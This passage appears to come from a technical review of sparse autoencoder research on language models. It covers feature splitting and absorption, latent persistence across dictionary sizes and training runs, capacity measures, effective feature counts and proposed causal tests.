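z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ + λz₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ − λa₁)

For any positive λ, the right-hand side uses two latents on the same inputs as the left. Absorption corresponds to a negative λ, which reduces the parent's activation whenever the child is present. That worked for "short" because both features had strength 1. If the child is sometimes stronger than the parent, the parent's latent may need a negative activation, which dictionaries don't allow.

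*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* reaches a very different conclusion about large dictionaries because it studies a different objective. Under an L1 penalty, the best dictionary becomes finer as it grows, until each ray in the data, meaning all activation vectors that differ only in length, has its own latent. The objective of Peng and colleagues has no L1 penalty and only limits how many latents may be active. Their theorems assume that this limit equals K, which nobody knows for a real model.

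### Tests on two embedding models

The theory leads to three predictions. Many latents in a small dictionary should have counterparts in every larger one. Dictionaries trained on different texts should share the latents for features that are common in both. Sufficiently large dictionaries should have latents for both general and specific features.

Peng and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on about 90 million vectors from Google's gemini-embedding-2 and NVIDIA's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. The two models' vectors have 3,072 and 4,096 numbers respectively. They allowed 32 active latents per vector in dictionaries of up to 4,096 latents, 128 in the two largest, and 64 in those in between.

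A latent counted as persistent if it could be matched one-to-one with a latent in every larger dictionary, at a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. At size 4,096, 72.6% of latents for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron persisted when compared by direction, and 59.7% and 66.4% persisted when compared by activation. In simulated data with true atoms, on average 94% to 96% of latents persisted by activation, even at a stricter threshold of 0.8. The embeddings therefore fit the theory less well than ideal data, although they may contain far more atoms than the largest dictionary can hold.

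A control with new random starting weights helps to interpret these figures. For Gemini, the researchers retrained three dictionaries and matched their directions to the originals:

| Dictionary size | Matched after retraining at the same size | Matched in every larger dictionary | Number of larger dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 8 |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 5 |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 2 |

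At size 32,768, about half the latents do not persist, but nearly as many do not reappear when only the starting weights change, so dictionary size is not the main cause. At size 512, at least 32% of all latents (91.8% minus 59.2%) reappear after retraining but have no match in at least one larger dictionary. These are the best candidates for latents that split, or for blurred mixtures that larger dictionaries separate. The same subtraction gives lower minimums of 14% at size 4,096 and 6% at 32,768, partly because those sizes have fewer larger dictionaries to match.

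More frequent latents were more likely to persist, as the recovery principle predicts. Larger dictionaries had about as many broad latents as smaller ones, plus a longer tail of narrow ones. By contrast, when the researchers sorted the embeddings into more clusters, all the clusters became smaller.

The second prediction was tested by training dictionaries of 16,384 latents on different collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components. Overlap between the texts therefore does not explain all of the agreement.

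High persistence can occur alongside a lot of splitting. Even if every latent in a dictionary of 4,096 matched one in a dictionary of 131,072, the other 97% of the larger dictionary would have no match. Those latents could represent new features, or they could be variants of existing ones, such as a hundred latents for the word "the" in different contexts.

### The latent for "a" that weakens and returns

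To test the third prediction, Peng and colleagues used three sets of categories with known hierarchies: the first letters of words, cities with their countries and continents, and species. For each category, they chose the latent that best identified its members on half of the data and tested it on the other half. The chosen latents performed best in dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents at every level of all three hierarchies, from continents down to countries and from kingdoms down to genera.

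The Gemini latent for words starting with "a" got worse before it got better. The table shows how many words with each two-letter beginning activated it:

| Dictionary size | Active latents allowed | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the dictionary of 2,048 latents, separate latents cover most words starting with "ab", "ap" and "as". Their directions each include part of the general "a" direction, which is the pattern of absorption. The general latent's direction hardly changes, so comparing directions alone would not show that the latent now covers fewer words.

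Peng and colleagues explain the sequence with a family of three atoms, for pets, cats and dogs. The table gives the directions a dictionary would learn and the average squared error on a text about a cat, assuming perpendicular directions of length one:

| Latents for the family | Directions | Active on a cat text | Error, all strengths 1 | Error, strengths vary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × pet + cat + dog | 1 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
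| 2 | pet + cat, pet + dog | 1 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 3 | pet, cat, dog | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With two latents, neither responds to pets in general. Adding a third brings the general latent back only if the strengths vary independently, as in the last column, and the dictionary allows two latents from this family to be active at once. Without independent strengths, two latents already reconstruct everything. If only one latent could be active at a time, a latent active on every pet text would keep the cat and dog latents from ever being active.

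When Peng and colleagues allowed 128 active latents in the smaller dictionaries too, the dip for "a" disappeared. They suggest that splitting may result mainly from too strict a limit on active latents. In the main series, both the size and the limit increased, so the return of the general latent is not evidence that a larger dictionary alone would have restored it. They did not train the opposite control, a dictionary of 131,072 latents with only 32 active. The series with a fixed limit of 128 also covers only five of the nine sizes and leaves out 2,048, where the loss in the table occurred.

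Allowing more active latents lowered the persistence of the 4,096-latent dictionary for Gemini from 72.6% to 58.7%, and persistence also fell in four of the other five comparisons. According to Shi and colleagues, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that allowing too few active latents mixes correlated features, while allowing too many produces mixtures of another kind. They concluded that many commonly used dictionaries allow too few.

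The theory may also explain the clusters of similar directions in earlier dictionaries. If several latents each include part of the same general direction, their directions will be similar. Among the best latents for words starting with "a", the median similarity was 0.14 in the 32,768-latent dictionary and 0.01 in the largest one. If the theory is right, latents for "the" could be somewhat less similar in a dictionary with more latents and a looser limit. Bricken and colleagues had attributed the similarity between these latents to their similar effects on the model's output.

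### Comparing the two studies

Both studies found latents that recur at several sizes and latents that appear only in larger dictionaries. They differ mainly in what they measured and how they set the sparsity:

| | Leask and colleagues | Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | One vector per token | One vector per text |
| Sparsity | L1 penalty for GPT-2, with 35 to 44 latents active on average | Fixed limit, rising from 32 to 128 |
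| Direction of comparison | From the larger dictionary to the smaller | From the smaller dictionary to every larger one |
| Matching rule | Any similar latent will do | Each latent needs its own partner |

There is little dispute that small dictionaries are incomplete, since the recovery principle predicts that they leave out rare features, which would then appear as novel latents in larger ones. The disagreement is over whether the latents in large dictionaries are basic units. If the atomic theory is right, the combined latents in GPT-2 could have formed because the number of active latents was held near 40 while the dictionary grew 128-fold. Repeating the meta-SAE test on large dictionaries with more active latents would show whether the combinations break up.

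In earlier work on embeddings, *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries on embeddings of about 420,000 astronomy and computer science abstracts. Here too, some latents recurred almost unchanged in larger dictionaries, while others split into narrower topics. Recurrence was more common when few latents could be active at once. Single dictionaries also contained families of latents, with a broad parent and several narrower children. So general and specific latents can coexist in dictionaries of only 3,072 to 9,216 latents, at least for embeddings of a narrow range of texts.

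It is uncertain whether this carries over to next-token models. An embedding summarizes a whole text, which can mention food, music and France in any combination and to any degree. A residual-stream vector belongs to one position in a text, where the current token accounts for much of the activation. The token either is "the" or is not, so a feature for "the" may have nearly the same strength every time it is active. If the context feature also has a fairly constant strength, one latent for "the" in algebra reconstructs the pair almost perfectly, and separate latents for the token and the context would add little. This case matches the column of the pet table where all strengths are 1. The theorems exclude it because they require strengths to vary. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as a natural next test.

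### Which latents recur across training runs

Dictionaries can differ even when their size and data are the same. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2's residual stream, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active at a time. All saw the same data in the same order, and only the starting weights differed. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries had a latent with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7.

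About 52% of latents were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs. About 10% were unstable and reappeared in at most 5%. On average, a latent had a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. Comparisons between sizes should account for this, since some latents would have no match even between dictionaries of the same size.

Stable latents were active on 0.44% of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18%. To allow for this difference, the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones. Removing the stable latents still damaged both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more. Automatic descriptions of unstable latents often mentioned fragments of words (39%, against 11% for stable latents), while descriptions of stable latents more often mentioned phrases.

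The unstable latents occupy a similar space from run to run, so they are not simply noise. Together, their directions span fewer effective dimensions than those of the stable latents (about 60% of the model's dimensions, compared with 80%). Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that latents from different runs point in different directions within the same space. They reproduced this with synthetic data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features had unrelated directions and another 20 all lay in one plane. Dictionaries found the 80 almost every time, but latents for the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. This shows that the mechanism can make latents unstable, but it does not prove that it accounts for every unstable latent in GPT-2, and a space with 60% of the model's dimensions is not very small.

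*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026), a theoretical paper, predicts a similar division. It proves that the best solutions for linear autoencoders all span the same space, and that the training procedure selects the directions within it. For sparse autoencoders, it predicts that starting weights and regularization determine whether they agree on individual directions, but have less effect on whether they agree on the spaces. If several latents for "the" lie in one such space, the number of latents could be less informative than the space they span.

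Longer training reduced the unstable share until it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. Increasing the number of active latents from 32 to 80 improved reconstruction but raised the unstable share from 5% to 12%. Allowing more active latents may therefore bring back a general latent, as it did for "a" in the Gemini embeddings, while making other latents less reproducible. Dictionaries with an L1 penalty were the most stable, with under 1% of latents unstable, but their reconstructions were worse at similar sparsity.

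Gerasimov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights. Most of the stable latents disappeared, but many of the remaining latents still had plausible automatic descriptions. Recurrence across runs is therefore better evidence that a latent depends on what the model learned than a good description is. It is not evidence that the latent is a basic unit, because a sparsity penalty can produce the same combined latents in every run.

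## How much of a network a concept takes up: capacity measures and causal tests

The number of latents a dictionary has for a concept may not track how much of the network the concept takes up, whether that is measured in dimensions, parameters or share of the influence on the output. For example, if a dictionary has a hundred latents for "the" and one for base64, that doesn't by itself show that "the" takes up far more of the model.

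### Where a network spends its dimensions

Scherlis and colleagues treat a layer's width as a budget. Feature i gets a capacity C_i between 0 and 1, which is the same quantity as the dimensionality in the toy networks of 2022, and the capacities can add up to no more than the width. To find the division with the lowest loss L, they look at each feature's marginal benefit, −∂L/∂C_i, which is how fast the loss falls as the feature gets more capacity. At the best division there is a threshold λ such that:

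- a feature that shares dimensions has a marginal benefit of exactly λ
- a feature with a full dimension still has a marginal benefit of at least λ
- a dropped feature would have a marginal benefit of at most λ even for its first bit of capacity

If one of two features that share capacity would gain more from a little extra capacity than the other, moving some to it would reduce the loss, so the original division could not have been optimal.

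Take three features, for English, French and Latin text, with invented marginal benefits of 10 − 4C, 5 − 4C and 4 − 4C. The best divisions are:

| Width | English | French | Latin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 5/8 | 3/8 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With one dimension, English gets the full capacity, because its marginal benefit there is still 6, while French's would start at 5. With two, French and Latin share the second dimension, and both have a marginal benefit of 2.5. Sharing lowers the loss by 3.56, compared with 3 if French had the whole dimension. French and Latin lie along one axis, with squared lengths in the ratio 5 to 3. Scherlis and colleagues proved that suitable directions exist for any division of capacity that adds up to the width.

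Features share dimensions only when giving a feature more capacity has diminishing returns. If each extra unit of capacity helped more than the last, the best allocation would give every feature a whole dimension or nothing. Scherlis and colleagues studied when returns diminish in a network that must compute a weighted sum of squared features, Σ v_i x_i², with fewer neurons than features. The result depends on the features' kurtosis k, which is the average fourth power divided by the square of the average square. Features share dimensions only if k is above 3, the value for a normal distribution. If a feature is active with probability p and its active values are uniformly distributed around zero, k is 1.8/p, so sharing requires p < 0.6.

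In this model, a feature gets a full dimension if its importance v_i is above λ and no capacity if v_i is below 2λ/(k − 1). At p = 0.1 the upper limit is 8.5 times the lower one, and at p = 0.01 it is about 90 times. Rarer features therefore share dimensions over a wider range of importance. The exact limits are specific to the quadratic model, but networks with two other activation functions showed the same general pattern.

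By this rule, a separate direction for "the" in algebra gets capacity only to the extent that it lowers the loss, regardless of how many contexts a researcher can tell apart.

### A hundred directions in one and a half dimensions

The capacity formula also shows how little a large number of directions may take up. Suppose a model really does have a hundred features for "the", with directions of length one and a dot product of 0.8 between each pair, and that no other feature overlaps with them. Each then has a capacity of

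1/(1 + 99 × 0.8²) ≈ 0.0155

The hundred latents together use about 1.55 dimensions. They would use 100 if their directions were perpendicular, and the true total would be at most 1 if the dictionary had split a single feature. A count of one hundred latents is compatible with all three cases.

However, 100 could also be a reasonable answer for the cluster, because its directions span 100 dimensions, although most of their squared length lies along their average. The formula also counts the overlap between two features in full even if they never occur together. Features for "the" in different contexts never do, so they could be easy to tell apart despite their tiny capacities. Shi and colleagues stress that capacity is a geometric statistic, which does not measure how accurately a decoder can recover a feature or whether the network uses it. If the directions come from a dictionary, the formula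 measures the capacities of the dictionary's features, which may differ from the network's own.

Computing a feature uses different resources from storing it. "The" in algebra is a logical AND of a token and a context, and Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit (2024) on such ANDs. If only a few features are active at once, the number of dimensions needed to store d on-off features grows only as log d. But a network design that can be set to compute any ordering of d chosen ANDs needs on the order of d log d bits of parameters. Going from 2,000 token-context pairs to 4,000 would barely change the number of dimensions needed but would more than double the bits of parameters. This bound applies to a design that can handle every such ordering, so a network that computes one particular set of pairs may need less. Still, a concept with many variants could need few dimensions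 but many parameters, and a count of latents measures neither.

### How the loss falls with width

If wider models have a lower loss because their features interfere less, we should be able to learn something about how features share space from how the loss falls as width increases. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu et al., 2025) pursues this idea and distinguishes two regimes.

In weak superposition, a network stores the most frequent features with little overlap and drops the rest, so most of its loss comes from the dropped features. Suppose the i-th most frequent feature has a frequency proportional to i^(−α), with α above 1. The combined frequency of all features beyond the first m then falls roughly as m^(−(α−1)). At α = 1.5, doubling the width would reduce this loss by only 29%.

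In strong superposition, the network stores essentially all the features, and the loss comes from interference. If the directions are spread evenly in a network of width m, their squared overlaps average about 1/m, so doubling the width halves the loss. Shi and colleagues report that simulations support this prediction, but not for every distribution of features. When the frequencies fall steeply enough, the geometry changes and the scaling exponent approaches 2(α − 1) instead of 1.

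Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on open language models and found that the part of the loss that depends on width was proportional to width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. Doubling the width therefore removes about 47% of that part, close to the predicted 50%. They treated each token in the vocabulary as one feature and measured overlaps in the matrix that turns the final running vector into logits. Token frequencies also fall at a rate (α near 1) for which the toy model predicts a loss proportional to 1/m.

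The match is good evidence that interference between tokens matters in that last step, though other mechanisms could produce a similar exponent. It does not show how much of an MLP layer "the" takes up, because the analysis did not measure intermediate layers and counts "the" as one feature no matter how many contexts the model distinguishes. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) estimates how many nearly perpendicular directions fit in a model's width, but the estimate is extremely sensitive to how much overlap is allowed and does not divide the total among concepts.

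### Counting effective features

*Superposition as Lossy Compression* tries to count features without knowing their directions. It fits a dictionary and calculates each latent's share p_i of the total activation, summed over many inputs. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

The effective number of latents, F, is 4 when four latents have equal shares of the activation. If one latent has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6, so rare and weak latents add little. In one MLP layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, about 21,000 latents were active at least sometimes, but the effective number was 5,600. The paper's measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons.

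In a test on 100 toy networks, each with 20 features and 5 neurons, the ratio calculated from dictionaries correlated at 0.94 with the ratio calculated from the true weights. So the method can rank networks by superposition when the dictionary is good.

Feature splitting inflates this count, F, even when the model has not changed. Replacing a latent that has a share s of the activation with n equal latents multiplies F by n^s, if the total activation stays the same. For example, if a latent for "the" has 4% of the activation and splits into a hundred equal latents, F rises by 20%. Common concepts have the largest effect on the count, and they also split most.

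The paper tests how serious this is with a task where the number of meaningful features is limited. The network receives a string of bits and has to report whether the number of ones in certain positions is odd or even. There are three such tasks, each with four bits. The network has 64 hidden neurons, and the dictionaries range from 32 latents (half that number) to 1,024 (16 times that number).

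| Weight of the L1 penalty | Effective features as the dictionary grows |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | Keep increasing at every size tested |
| 0.1 and above | Level off |
| 10 | Suppressed, because the penalty silences the latents |

The paper attributes the growth under the weak penalty to splitting. It is encouraging that the count need not grow with the dictionary, but a count that levels off could still be wrong. The paper recommends comparing networks under identical settings and not treating F as a literal number of features.

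A penalty weight of 0.1 is not safe in general either. In the two-cluster example of Makelov and colleagues, the loss favoured splitting at weights up to about 7. The two weights cannot be compared directly, because the right weight depends on the size of the activations and how they vary. In a language model, a researcher can check whether F levels off, but has no counterpart to the three known tasks to check it against. The total could also stay stable while some latents split and others stop activating.

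The paper suggests that future counts could merge latents that always occur together, since these are probably pieces of one feature. Merging would not help with "the", because its latents activate on different tokens and so almost never occur together, whether they are separate features or pieces of one.

### Dictionaries trained on the model's output

All these counts start from a dictionary that has to reproduce the activations, so they can include variation that the model ignores. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, changed what the dictionary has to reproduce. They compared three training objectives, all with an L1 penalty and with the language model's own weights held fixed:

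- The ordinary objective is the squared error between the activations and their reconstruction.
- The end-to-end objective puts the reconstruction into the model, runs the remaining layers, and measures how far the predicted probabilities move from the original ones. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical.
- The third objective adds the squared errors in the activations of all later layers, so that the model also reaches its prediction by a similar route.

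The difference between the objectives matters when the directions along which a layer varies most are not the ones that most affect the output. Suppose a layer varies along two perpendicular directions, with nine times as much variance along the first as along the second, and only the second affects the output. Reproducing the first direction then improves the ordinary objective nine times as much as reproducing the second, but doesn't improve the end-to-end objective at all.

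Braun and colleagues trained their dictionaries on GPT-2 small. With the same number of active latents, both output-trained versions raised the model's loss less than 45% as much as the ordinary dictionary did. When dictionaries at layer 6 raised the loss by similar amounts, the ordinary one needed 69 active latents per token and used about 26,000 in total, while the version that also matched later layers needed 37 and used about 15,000. By automated scoring, that version's latents were at least as easy to interpret as the ordinary dictionary's.

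#### 593 latents against two

The two dictionaries differed most strikingly at layer 10. On a map of both dictionaries' directions, a single region contained 593 latents from the ordinary dictionary and two from the version trained on the output and later layers. The latents in that region had no common meaning, but they all pointed away from the first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most.

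That principal component has very large values at the first position of every text. The output-trained dictionary reproduced those values almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.996) but did badly at all other positions (0.262). To test whether the poor reconstruction mattered, the researchers replaced the component's value at every later position with its value from another text. The model's predictions hardly changed, with a KL divergence of 0.01. Each of the next 29 principal components had a larger effect.

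An ordinary dictionary can therefore use hundreds of latents to represent variation that barely affects the model's computation. This is the best evidence against using the number of latents to measure how much of the network something takes up. However, the 593 latents had only their geometry in common, so they aren't an example of one concept splitting.

In layer 6, one region of the map contained 31 ordinary latents and 20 output-trained ones for words such as "by" and "from". The ordinary latents distinguished "led by", "stop by" and "killed by", while the output-trained ones responded to "by" or "from" in a broad range of contexts. In another region, 67 ordinary latents and only three output-trained ones predicted words that open a new sentence, such as "However" in technical text or "Then" in recipes. But a third region had 8 ordinary latents and 19 output-trained ones of a similar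 kind. The output-trained dictionary also had about 48 latents for the marker that separates documents, compared with two in the ordinary dictionary. Training on the output therefore changes which distinctions a dictionary makes, but doesn't always reduce their number.

End-to-end training also keeps the L1 penalty, which can still favour combined latents for a token and its context. With the end-to-end objective alone, dictionaries with different random seeds learned quite different latents, and the later layers reached similar predictions through different activations. Adding the later layers' activations to the objective largely solved these two problems, but training took two to three and a half times as long as for an ordinary dictionary.

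Directions with little variance can also have a large influence on a model's output. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 report by Gurnee and colleagues, who split the vectors for various concepts into two parts. One part was built from directions to which the model's choice of words is sensitive, and it had only 6 to 7% of the variance. When the researchers exchanged that part for another concept's, the new concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they exchanged the remaining part, which had over 90% of the variance. The models are proprietary and nobody seems to have replicated the result, but it suggests that a reconstruction with a small error could still omit much of what influences the output.

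### What a causal test of split latents would have to show

The narrower latents for "the" in the one-layer model favour different next words, so they are not copies of each other. To show that they are separate features of the model, a test would have to rule out the additive code.

One could take a passage about machine learning and, at the word "the", replace the contribution of the latent for "the" in machine learning with that of the latent for "the" in algebra, at the algebra latent's usual strength. If the two latents were arbitrary pieces of one feature, the predictions should stay the same. If "quotient" becomes more likely, the latents have different effects, but that could also happen if each were just the sum of a token direction and a context direction.

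A second intervention can separate these cases. It leaves "the" unchanged and adds the average difference between activations for "a" in algebra and "a" in machine learning. This changes the context without using anything specific to "the". In the earlier invented example, the logit for "quotient" was 6 for "the" in algebra, 2 for "a" in algebra, and 0 for both words in machine learning. If the latents reproduce these logits and the readout is linear, swapping the latents raises the logit from 0 to 6, while changing only the context raises it from 0 to 2. The gap of 4 is what an additive code cannot produce. In a deeper model, later layers might combine the token and the context. The two interventions would then have the same effect, which would be evidence that the layer under study keeps the token and the context separate.

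The test would need controls, such as sorting the inputs of a broad "the" latent into random groups and swapping the groups' average directions. If this changed the predictions as much as swapping the real latents, the test would not be measuring anything about the split. Controls are needed because interventions can succeed with directions that training hardly shaped. Shi and colleagues report that Korznikov and colleagues (2026) kept parts of a dictionary at or near their random starting values, and it scored 0.73 on a benchmark of causal edits, against 0.72 for a fully trained one. On a more specific task in GPT-2 small, however, trained dictionaries did clearly better than one with random directions.

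A latent must also be active when the model uses the feature. In a toy experiment by Bal (2026), also described by Shi and colleagues, 22 features each had a latent with nearly the right direction. Two of these latents were inactive whenever their feature was present, and this rose to as many as 17 in a deliberately degraded dictionary. Inserting such a latent by hand could change the output, even though the latent never helps describe the model's normal behaviour.

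Turning the results into an amount is harder still. Removing latents one at a time can underestimate how much of the network a concept takes up if other latents carry the same information. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, removing a single neuron for French text raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters and by 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion. Information about French is presumably no less useful to the larger model, so that model probably spreads it over more neurons. For "the", one would have to remove the latents both separately and as a group.

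Shi and colleagues list how to define capacity for causally relevant features as an open question. A definition would have to specify the candidate features, the permitted interventions, the smallest effect that counts and the behaviour that should stay unchanged. It would also need a rule against counting the same direction twice. Otherwise, a hundred slightly different copies of one "the" direction would all pass the test, and the count would again depend on the size of the dictionary.

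As of September 2026, Shi and colleagues knew of no study showing that the latents sharing the position attribute in GPT-2 small have distinct causal roles. It is also unknown whether the latents for "the" do. The one-layer model would be a good place to test this, because its readout is nearly linear and researchers could calculate the effect of each swap almost directly from the weights.
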